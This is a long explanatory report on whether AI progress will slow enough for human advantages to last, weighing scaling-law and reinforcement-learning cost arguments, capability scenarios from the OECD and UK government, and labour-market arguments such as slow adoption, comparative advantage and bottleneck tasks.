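# Will AI progress slow enough for human advantages to last? The arguments, the labour-market evidence and the probabilities

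## The question, the scenarios and the terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved quickly in recent years, and economists, forecasters and AI researchers disagree about how long this will continue and how it will affect the value of human work. Some expect progress to slow while people can still do much that machines cannot. Others think human work will keep its value even if machines keep improving, because someone has to direct them, check them and take responsibility for what they do. A third group expects progress to stay fast and erode human advantages one after another.

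The debate conflates three questions that need separate answers, since someone can be right about one and wrong about the other two. The questions are how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast firms and people adopt them in everyday use (diffusion), and what happens to the jobs and pay of people whose work AI can do.

In this report, a plateau (or stall) means that the best AI systems stop getting noticeably better and stay at that level for years. Claims clerks could keep losing their jobs during a plateau, because an insurer without a claims-handling system could still buy one next year, and its competitors the year after. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that coding assistants spread among software developers within one to four years of release, while diagnostic systems that match doctors in research settings often need another three to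 five years before hospitals use them widely. With lags this long, people could still be losing jobs to AI in the early 2030s even if a plateau began in 2027.

The opposite case is fast progress with steady employment. The UK Government Office for Science describes one such future, "Augmented Growth", in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a report for policymakers. In this scenario, AI can automate most of what a remote worker does by 2030, but law, custom and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of cutting staff, and unemployment stays the same.

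### How current systems are made

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, developers have the network predict what comes next in an immense body of text or other data. After each error, the training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make that error less likely. Bengio and colleagues report that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but does not train it specifically to complete tasks.

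In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Scores are easy to produce when a computer can check the answer, for example by testing whether a program works. They are hard to get or missing when nobody can tell for years whether a choice was good, as with picking a new direction for research. Much of the argument about AI and jobs depends on how far the skills a model learns on checkable tasks carry over to tasks that are hard to score.

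Developers can also spend more computing power on running a model, called inference compute, rather than on training it. A model with more inference compute writes out intermediate steps, tries alternatives and compares them before it answers. The same model can therefore do better or worse on a hard problem depending on how much computing power its user pays for, so any claim about what AI can do depends on how much is spent, even if the amount isn't stated.

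A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's prediction error and the computing power, data and parameters that went into training it. Roughly, each tenfold increase in computing power brings a predictable improvement, and Bengio and colleagues note that the pattern has held while models grew about a millionfold. The pattern is based on past observation and may not continue at untried sizes. It also concerns prediction error, which is not a direct measure of usefulness. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, for example, even though the model had improved about as much as scaling laws implied.

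### Measuring what AI can do, and to whose work

The most common measure in this debate is the time horizon, from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced it, timed skilled people on tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, that ranged from fixes taking a few minutes to projects taking days. They gave the same tasks to AI models and estimated each model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model has a 50% chance of finishing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which lists its current figures, also gives an 80% horizon, which is always shorter and often much shorter. In 2025 the best systems had a 50% horizon of about two and a half hours and an 80% horizon of 20 to 30 minutes.

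A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks of this type that would take a skilled person two hours. The AI itself may need far less time. These tasks come with clear instructions and a way to check the result, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can take over any two hours of somebody's job.

*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that by November 2026 leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, up from 12 hours in February. Models are strongest at coding and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon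 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Everyday work is also messier than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that estimates built on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the 80% horizon OpenAI found in its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR's own *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added that the capabilities were getting harder to measure.

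To study AI's effects on employment, researchers often start from exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. High exposure doesn't determine what happens to workers, because AI may complement their labour, which raises its value, or substitute for it, which lowers its value. Replacement is the narrower case in which employment, hours or pay fall because AI does the work. A profession could therefore have 40% of its tasks exposed without any of its members having lost pay.

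### The OECD's four scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, February 2026) sets out four ways that AI capabilities could develop. It was written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. The table shows task lengths at 50% success in mid-2030, using METR's method of measurement.

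| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Software tasks | Using a computer | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | About what it could in 2025: short, clearly scoped tasks, with made-up facts still a problem | 4 hours | 3 minutes | Write detailed prompts, supply the context, review the results |
| Progress slows | Serves as a useful assistant on well-defined tasks of hours to days | 2 days | 3 hours | Define the tasks, give detailed guidance, review important decisions |
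| Progress continues | Completes many month-long professional tasks, if they are wholly digital | 24 days | Over a month | Set the direction and the limits |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at most or all cognitive work | Over a month | Over a month | Collaborate where needed; keep a lead in much physical work |

Simple assumptions about doubling produce these lengths. In the stalling case, Hobbs and colleagues double the 2025 horizon once and then hold it fixed. In the continuing case, the horizon for software keeps doubling every seven months, which allows about eight doublings before mid-2030 and turns two hours into roughly 500. In the slowing case, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so only four or five fit and two hours becomes 30 to 60. (The arithmetic works only if a "day" means 24 hours of work, so the two days in the table are a little more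 than an ordinary working week.) In the accelerating case, each doubling comes 10% faster than the last. Over less than five years, these modest differences in pace determine whether the result is an assistant that needs a supervisor or a system that can work on a project for months.

The OECD also grades AI on nine scales from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. Late-2024 systems scored 2 or 3 on all of them. Under acceleration, the fastest of the four main scenarios, AI would reach 5 on the seven scales that cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, self-monitoring, learning and vision. It would reach only 4 on physical manipulation and robotic intelligence, so people would still have an advantage in physical tasks.

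Hobbs and colleagues use information up to October 2025 and assign no probabilities to their scenarios. The experts they consulted mostly described performance that matches the slowing and continuing scenarios, but considered a much wider range plausible. Because of the cut-off, parts of the scenarios may already be out of date. If leading models now handle software tasks that take a person about a working week, they are close to the task length that the slowing scenario gives for mid-2030, and the version of the stall in which software skills never exceed their 2025 level is already wrong. Progress could still stall at a higher level, and the paper gives the example of systems that advance rapidly through 2027 and then stop.

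### The UK government's five scenarios

GO-Science published its scenarios in June 2026, with a later starting point and a wider scope. It groups five futures into three trajectories for capability (progress has slowed, continued or taken off by 2030) and scores each future from 1 to 5 on several axes. Three of the axes closely match the three questions above. An earlier edition treated job losses as part of adoption, but GO-Science separated them after reviewers' comments to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how AI affects their jobs.

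| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | What happens to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses stay mostly within junior and routine roles |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Significant layoffs in the most exposed sectors |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment is stable and real wages grow faster |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment reaches recession levels |
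| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment passes recession levels while the economy grows rapidly |

Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but quite different labour markets. In Open Frontier, cheap models that any firm can download and adapt spread further, firms give them more freedom to act, and AI more often replaces staff. The same is true of Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, which have equal scores at a higher level of capability but different labour markets. Every cognitive occupation is exposed to AI in both, but in Transformation Economy only half of the people AI displaces find new work, many of them at lower pay.

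None of GO-Science's five scenarios includes a true plateau in AI capability. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and in the two slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. Otherwise the trajectories match the OECD's slowing, continuing and accelerating scenarios fairly well. Like the OECD, GO-Science does not estimate how likely each scenario is, whereas the forecasting surveys attach probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid progress. The scenarios also leave out any response by the UK government, so the job losses are what might happen if ministers did nothing. They generally assume that better AI leads to wider use, and none describes a world where AI is very capable but most organisations barely use it, though GO-Science accepts that this could happen.

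### The human advantages at issue

People who say humans will keep an advantage over AI usually mean one or more of six things: learning on the job, reliability, judgement in unfamiliar situations, physical skill, social trust and legal responsibility. Economists also count comparative advantage, the ability to do a task while giving up less other work, so humans can have an advantage even in tasks that AI does better.

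A new employee learns a firm's habits, clients and unwritten rules over some months, but deployed models generally do not learn this way. According to Hobbs and colleagues, a model can instead keep notes and look things up, or hold recent material in its context window, the text it can consider at once. In some systems the window has room for eight novels. Its contents disappear when the session ends. Developers can train the model further on new data, but people normally have to start and direct that training.

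Reliability means how often the work is right without anyone checking it. An 80% success rate looks good on a benchmark but would get many professionals dismissed, and Bengio and colleagues think it is probably too low for unsupervised use in many professional settings. Judgement in unfamiliar situations means the work that GO-Science leaves to skilled people in its scenarios of slow AI progress, such as setting goals, negotiating and making decisions that depend on values. Physical skill means handling objects and moving about in places not set up for robots.

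Better technology could erode any of these, though not necessarily all at the same time. The OECD paper includes variations in which one weakness persists while the rest of the technology improves. "Forgetful AI" reasons well but cannot durably learn, and "Digital-Only AI" remains poor at physical work. A nurse and an accountant could have very different prospects in such a world, even with the same most capable AI systems.

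Social trust and legal responsibility depend less on what the machine can do. Patients, parents or voters may want a person even where a machine performs better, and GO-Science expects such preferences to last longest in fields like social care, entertainment and education. The law may require a named human to approve a decision and be liable for it. These protections can last after machines outperform people, but they can also become a formality. In Take-Off, people still formally approve the major strategic decisions but almost always accept AI recommendations that they struggle to understand. It is unclear how much an employer would pay for such approval.

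## The case that AI progress will slow

How fast AI improves will partly determine how long people keep an edge over it in learning on the job, reliability and judgement. People who expect progress to slow argue that each improvement costs more than the last, and that the gains since 2024 came from a cheap source that is nearly used up. They also argue that current models lack abilities that more of the same training won't give them, and that most technologies eventually level off. Rising costs would slow progress but not stop it, because more spending would still bring some improvement. Missing abilities could stop progress in some kinds of work, but it would resume if someone found a better method.

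### Diminishing returns

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that language models follow the scaling law L = A·C^(−a), where L is the reducible error (the part that more training can remove), C is the computing power used for training, and A and a are constants fitted to the data. They measured a at about 0.05. At that value, multiplying C by ten lowers the reducible error by only 11%, and halving the error requires multiplying C by 2^(1/a), which is 2^20, or about a million.

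Many people in the industry took these laws as a reason for confidence. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, treats them as evidence that scaling brings predictable but poor returns. This is hard to see on the usual charts because both axes are logarithmic, so a gently sloping line can represent a millionfold increase in computing power. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much computing power to train as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. In most fields, a project that needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would look like a failure. Ord cites estimates that the computing power used for leading models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes ten years.

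The millionfold figure holds only if all of the measured error can be reduced. Some of it can't be, because nobody can predict every next word of a text that someone else wrote. If half of the measured error were irreducible, the rest would be falling with an exponent near 0.1, and halving the reducible part would still take about a thousand times as much computing power.

The best reply is that a small fall in error can make a model much more useful. By Kaplan's formula, a 70-fold increase in computing power cuts the error by only 19%, yet people who used GPT-3 and then GPT-4 noticed a large difference. Most of the words in a solution are easy to predict, but a few hard ones decide whether it is right, so a slightly lower average error can turn many wrong answers into right ones. Ord accepts that the financial returns may grow much faster than the technical measures, and that very high costs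 could still be worth paying for a system able to do more than half of all human work.

Better methods also cut the computing power needed, by about threefold a year on the estimates Ord cites. A developer who also spends four times as much each year therefore gets the effect of a twelvefold increase, and the millionfold increase takes about five and a half years instead of ten. Ord replies that better methods lower the constant A but don't change the exponent, so the next halving needs another millionfold increase. If developers ran short of chips, power or money and had only the threefold yearly gain from better methods, each halving would take more than twelve years.

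People can also get more out of a model after training. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a projection, based on a scaling law, in which a billion-dollar version of a model would score only about 80% on a test and a trillion-dollar version only 90%. Record scores had already passed 90% because users had found better ways to apply existing models. The scaling law may have accurately predicted what a larger model alone would achieve, but it didn't account for these improvements in how people used the technology.

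### One-off gains from reasoning and reinforcement learning

From 2024, developers had a cheaper way to improve their models than ever larger pretraining runs. They could use reinforcement learning (RL) to train a model to reason at length before answering, as OpenAI first did with o1, released that September. Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that this produced a large boost that developers can't repeat at the same price. Some of the boost came from the training itself, but more came from letting the model write about 30 times as much before it answered. Developers pay for training once, but 30 times as much reasoning costs about 30 times as much every time someone uses the model.

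Ord compared the two sources of improvement using OpenAI's charts. On AIME, a mathematics exam for elite high-school students, 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%. A 100-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, and at that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take a 10,000-fold increase. The curve for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, fits this fairly well: a 10,000-fold increase raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

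Returns this poor hardly mattered while reinforcement learning used a tiny part of the computing power for training. The table shows what happens as that amount grows, starting from Ord's illustrative figure of 1% of the computing power used for pretraining.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
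| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5 times |

Each row brings about the same improvement, roughly what a model gains from reasoning three times as long. xAI seems to have reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025, and in October 2025 Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". By his rough estimate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a millionfold increase. For xAI, that would mean building five new data centres for every chip in the one that trained Grok 4, and using as much electricity as the world does in five years.

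*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, applies similar reasoning to METR's measure of task length. Time horizons had been doubling every seven months, but from 2024 they doubled about every three and a half, growing roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold. The essay's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to the seven-month rate in 2027, as reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. Two years at the faster pace would make horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, so AI would stay about two years ahead of the old trend. Readers noticed that the 80% horizon already seemed to have returned to its old growth rate after o3. The 50% horizon had not, though some readers suspected that measurement noise was inflating its latest values.

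The most careful reply to Ord is *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field. It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer reasoning useful, but estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens (the word fragments that models write) to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the cost despite its higher price per token. A job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it might cost $500 two years later.

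Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its charts, and Ord estimated the slopes from a handful of points. In a separate study of smaller training runs, one method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as steeply as another. OpenAI had little reason to make this training efficient at the time of o1, when it cost so little, and has probably improved it since.

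Falling costs help people who want today's capabilities next year more than developers trying to reach new ones, but they do help developers. If a lab spent a five- to tenfold yearly saving on longer reasoning instead of lower prices, it could afford 100 times as much reasoning after two or three years. In Ord's data, a 100-fold increase is enough to take a model from failing most of a test to passing most of it. This calculation is probably too generous, because part of the saving comes from training small models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that such models tend to be more brittle.

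Any slowdown so far has been partial. Faisal's figures for February and November 2026 imply that the time horizon doubled about every five months, counting a working week as 40 hours. That is slower than the pace the essay measured for 2024 and 2025, but faster than the pace it predicted would return. However, horizons this long are hard to measure.

### Limits of the method

More computing power may not help much if the method itself is at fault. Critics say current models are weak at learning on the job, or continual learning, and generalise poorly, so they need far more examples than a person and can still fail on a case that is only slightly new. Critics also suspect that models pass some tests by memorising answers, or close copies of them, that were in the training data. Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus have all made such arguments, though they disagree about what should replace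 the current approach.

Sutskever's doubts carry weight because he did as much as anyone to persuade the industry to scale. He co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which had published no research when it turned two. *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, summarises a November 2025 interview in which he called 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and said that AI was returning to an age of research. He expected more data and computing power to bring further progress but doubted they would produce another leap like those of the past decade, and he said that models generalised far worse than people.

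By July 2026 Sutskever sounded more confident about his own work. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," he said in a statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026), when a deal with the chipmaker Nvidia gave SSI about ten times as much computing power. A month later Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that a first product might be close, and 机器之心 passed on an unconfirmed rumour that a lab outside the leading group had made a breakthrough in continual learning. His emphasis had therefore shifted from the need for new ideas to scaling up one of his own before the autumn's mathematical proofs. He does not appear to have said publicly whether the proofs changed his view of how well models generalise.

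In July 2026 LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, was still calling large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. His company, AMI Labs, is building "world models", which learn to predict how a situation will change and how an action will affect it. In November his former colleague Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is "une drôle de superintelligence" (a funny sort of superintelligence), according to Imperatrice (2026), in *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*. His complaint is that a general intelligence should be able to learn to drive as a teenager does, whereas existing driverless taxis run on systems built for driving.

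Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, has the longest record as a critic of scaling. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but did not change his view of scaling. He pointed out that Alpöge, a gifted mathematician at Anthropic, had guided the company's model for months. The work also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that people had written for it over several years. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which astonished people but led to little outside chess.

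One of his lesser complaints was that the proof ran to 250,000 pages. Alpöge later admitted that this number was a joke and that the true length was about 60,000 pages (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #196*). The first version's length was therefore a poor sign of what the model could do.

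The proof seriously weakens the argument from memorisation, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written. Memorisation may still inflate scores on published tests, but it can't explain the most impressive results of 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, noted that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as arguing that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI.

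Marcus and Yudkowsky both think the method works best where somebody can check the result, but they disagree about how many problems that covers. Marcus is thinking of open-ended problems in biology, business and robotics, where nobody can check an answer as cleanly as Lean checks a proof. Yudkowsky is thinking of AI research, where a researcher can often train a model and measure whether it improved. If Yudkowsky is right about AI research, progress in other fields might follow indirectly, because AI could help find the methods they need.

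Faults in today's method are weak evidence for a long plateau, because a better method could replace it. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies that are trying to build one. The Forethought essay observes that the human mind learns without reading the whole internet, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible. Anyone who discovered how to do it could use existing data centres, and capabilities might then jump. A person who agrees with LeCun about language models could consistently expect slow progress until 2030 and very fast progress after that.

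### S-curves

Many technologies improve slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a limit, following an S-shaped curve. Aircraft speeds and the efficiency of steam engines are examples. The argument is that AI is on the steep part of such a curve, and that people who extend the recent trend in a straight line are repeating a mistake made about earlier technologies.

AI progress will very likely level off at some point, but the early part of an S-curve contains almost no information about where it will bend. The standard equation is f(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t−m))), where K is the ceiling, m is the date of the midpoint and r is the growth rate. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly K·e^(r(t−m)), which is exponential growth, so a higher ceiling with a later midpoint can produce almost the same early data. For instance, if time horizons double every seven months,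 a ceiling about a thousand times as high, reached about six years later, would fit the early measurements equally well.

Single tests can mislead in the other direction. No model can score above 100%, so scores on any test marked in percentages follow an S-curve, however fast the underlying ability is growing. Flattening at the top may only mean that the test has become too easy. Ord makes a related point about the o1 charts, whose straight lines are presumably the middle of an S-curve.

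A new method can also start producing gains before those from the old one level off. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described AI this way in a passage quoted in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. From 2020 to 2023 developers mainly scaled pretraining, and in 2024 reinforcement learning became a new focus. A new method can help as much as a very large increase in the old one. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped it as much as making the model 100,000 times as large and training it for 100,000 times as long.

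Stacking depends on someone finding the next method in time. Ord's point about a low starting base applies here too, because a new method looks impressive while developers spend little on it, but its exceptional growth ends once it takes a large share of the budget. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, offers some support to both sides. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, uses it as an example of a regularity that eventually weakened. But it had held for decades by then, so a prediction that it would end early would have been wrong.

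### Predictions of a wall, 2022 to 2025

Predictions that AI was about to stop improving go back well before the current debate. The term "hitting a wall" comes from a March 2022 article by Marcus, which said that scaling laws were only observations and that predicting words well was far from comprehension. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and LeCun ridiculed the article. In June 2024, The Obsolete Newsletter predicted that the next generation of language models would be a smaller improvement than GPT-4 had been. That November, news reports said that OpenAI's staff were disappointed with Orion, the model the company later released as GPT-4.5. Around the same time, Sutskever told Reuters that gains from pretraining had plateaued, and the investor Marc Andreessen said that models were all reaching the same ceiling.

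| Date | Prediction | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Marcus: deep learning is hitting a wall | GPT-4 arrived a year later and was much better, though it still made up facts |
| June 2024 | The Obsolete Newsletter: the next jump will be smaller | Right about GPT-4.5, but reasoning models soon brought a large jump by another route |
| November 2024 | Sutskever: gains from pretraining have plateaued | Largely right that pretraining was no longer enough by itself; overall progress sped up |
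| November 2024 | Andreessen: models are reaching the same ceiling on capabilities | Wrong: time horizons grew about tenfold a year |
| February 2025 | Marcus: longer reasoning is probably not enough to rescue generative AI | Far too pessimistic about mathematics and coding; unreliability elsewhere persists |
| October 2025 | Ord: cheap gains from reinforcement learning are nearly over | Capabilities kept rising in 2026; labs keep the figures on cost that would test the claim confidential |

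The people who did best made claims about one source of AI progress. Sutskever was talking about pretraining, and The Obsolete Newsletter said that models like o1 might offer another way forward. The newsletter was wrong to expect that AI overall would keep improving at a slower pace than before. Marcus's record is also mixed. In February 2025 he said that everyone was demonstrating longer reasoning on mathematics and coding, where developers could generate large amounts of checked data, and doubted that it would work as well in the open-ended world. He identified the right fields, but gave little sign of expecting AI to settle famous open problems in one of them within two years.

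Enthusiasts have also been wrong. Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025, and it was not. Failed predictions that progress would stall are therefore a reason to distrust confidently predicted dates in general, but only weak evidence that progress will stay fast.

The cost argument for a slowdown has held up well. Developers still need enormous increases in computing power for each fall in prediction error, and they can't scale up reinforcement learning from a tiny base a second time. Models are still better at work that a computer can check than at work it can't, and the models people use are still weak at continual learning. These limits don't show when progress will slow, so to predict a slowdown by 2028, for example, a sceptic must also argue that developers will find no new source of cheap gains before then. Developers have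 found one large source since pretraining took off in 2020, and one case is too few to estimate how often new ones appear.

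## The case that human work keeps its value as AI improves

Many people think human work will keep its value even if AI progress does not slow. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a survey of experts, found that their disagreement about the economy came mostly from different beliefs about what very capable AI would do to it, and less from beliefs about how soon such AI would arrive. Those who expect human work to keep its value argue that firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, that people may be worth hiring even for work that machines do better, and that the tasks left to people may become more valuable as machines take over the rest. Other economists have modelled what happens to wages if machines can eventually do those remaining tasks too.

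### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument from slow adoption is "AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity was, and they expect it to transform the economy over decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote at a machine-learning conference in Seoul, Narayanan described four stages that run at different speeds. First, researchers improve the models, which happens fast. Companies then build products from them, such as agents that write and test software. Early users find out what the products are good for. Finally, organisations rebuild themselves around the technology, which he thinks has hardly started even in software.

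The authors compare the adoption of AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and gears and belts carried its power to the machines. Owners first tried replacing steam with electric power and changing nothing else, which did not work. The gains came when they realized they could deliver electricity wherever they needed it and arrange the factory around an assembly line. They also had to train, hire and manage people differently, and the whole change took 40 years. More powerful generators would have done little to speed it up. In an interview with O'Reilly, the authors made the same point about business software. They expect developers to eventually generate programs on the spot for each client, but they think this will take decades and has little to do with how fast AI improves.

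The argument therefore does not depend on whether AI progress plateaus. Interest in the essay rose after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in 2025, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* called this strange, because the thesis had never relied on models being weak. By 2026 Narayanan was saying that existing models were good enough to transform the economy. Even if they stopped improving, he said, firms would spend a couple of decades removing the obstacles to using them.

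One obstacle is reliability. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, so a firm could give it those tasks and leave the rest to people. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, which would make it nearly useless for unsupervised work. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years and found that accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. The number of people using AI can also overstate how much they use it. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, reports that 40% of American adults used generative AI in 2024, but in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That gap may have changed since.

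Critics accept much of this but dispute what follows from it. *AI is not normal technology* argues that a technology with very unusual effects could also start gradually, so a gradual start does not make AI continuous with earlier technologies. It says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the labour market of 2035, but does not treat that as the main question. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* asks what happens if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. When machines replaced muscle, people could move to work that used their brains, but it is unclear where they would move next. *Lab vs. Life* points out that before ChatGPT most people would have considered "decades" quite fast.

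The 40 years may also be a poor guide, because factory owners had to rearrange buildings and heavy machinery, whereas a firm can start using an AI agent over the internet. The quick spread of coding assistants also suggests a much faster start, but Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about when firms reorganise around a tool, not when people begin using it.

In his keynote, Narayanan added the explicit condition that the framework holds unless some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike those of the past. His example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. He takes the possibility seriously but doesn't think it would suddenly put everyone out of work. A new medicine, for instance, would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years. He also said that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human scientific creativity,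 but the autumn's mathematical proofs have since weakened that claim, at least where a computer can check the result.

If he is right about timing, AI poses little threat to someone near retirement. What people can earn once firms have adapted matters more for a 20-year-old, because decades of delay may cover only part of a career.

### Comparative advantage and the ceiling on pay

People may still have useful work when machines are better at everything. Suppose an AI system can produce either 100 analyses or 20 consultations in an hour, while a person can produce two of either.

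| | Analyses per hour | Consultations per hour | Analyses given up for each consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The person should do consultations. Every two consultations the person does mean two fewer analyses from them, but save the AI a tenth of an hour, in which it can produce ten. Total output therefore rises by eight analyses. This is comparative advantage, which David Ricardo applied to trade between countries. Daniel Susskind's *What will remain for people to do* illustrates it with the footballer Lionel Messi. Even if Messi were the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football, because every hour of knitting would cost him an hour of a footballer's income.

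In this example, the person's hourly wage can't exceed a tenth of the AI's hourly price, because a customer can get two consultations, an hour of the person's work, from a tenth of an hour of AI. If the AI costs $200 an hour, the person can earn at most $20. If the AI's price falls to $20, that limit falls to $2, even though the person's comparative advantage hasn't changed. The person could always switch to analyses, which sets a minimum wage too, but only at a fiftieth of the AI's price.

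How much this hurts depends on what the person buys. An analysis takes a hundredth of an AI hour, so an hour's pay at the wage ceiling buys ten analyses whether an AI hour costs $200 or $20. Someone who needed only things AI produces would be no worse off. But cheaper AI does not create more land in popular cities, and a person earning $2 an hour could not pay a rent set when wages were $20.

The ceiling also falls if the AI improves most at the person's own specialty. Suppose it learns to do 100 consultations an hour while its speed at analyses stays the same. Two consultations from the person then save the AI a fiftieth of an hour, which is enough time for it to produce two analyses in return. The person could have produced those alone, so trading with the AI no longer brings a benefit.

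Susskind says comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a living wage. In his own earlier models, people crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. The high cost of machines can also protect workers, but only until the machines get cheaper. For example, robots can fold laundry more productively than people, but a human cleaner costs much less.

The table also leaves out the cost of passing work between people and AI. In *Chaining tasks, redefining work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps and let AI carry out neighbouring steps as a chain. They find that the logic of comparative advantage can then fail. Even if a person is relatively good at the fifth of ten steps, a firm might give that step to the AI because interrupting the chain would cost more than the person's help was worth.

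### Bottleneck tasks

Pay can behave very differently while some tasks still need a person. If AI does a share s of a job instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the job takes 1 − s of its original time, so the largest possible speed-up is 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.8, the job can be done at most five times as fast, no matter how good the AI is at its 80%.

Narayanan makes a similar argument about software. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to take responsibility for it. Writing and debugging were perhaps a third of the work, so by the formula, an engineer whose AI wrote perfect code instantly would be only 1.5 times as fast. He thinks this helps explain why coding agents have not replaced software engineers, and adds that the work of deciding and delivering may be growing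 as AI reduces the coding.

When AI can do only part of a job, the people who do the rest can benefit greatly. If AI handles 80% of a job, each hour of human work supports five times as much output as before. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, finds that automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the others, and that a shortage of this essential work then holds back growth across the economy. Once machines can do the whole task, human work no longer limits growth, and demand for it falls.

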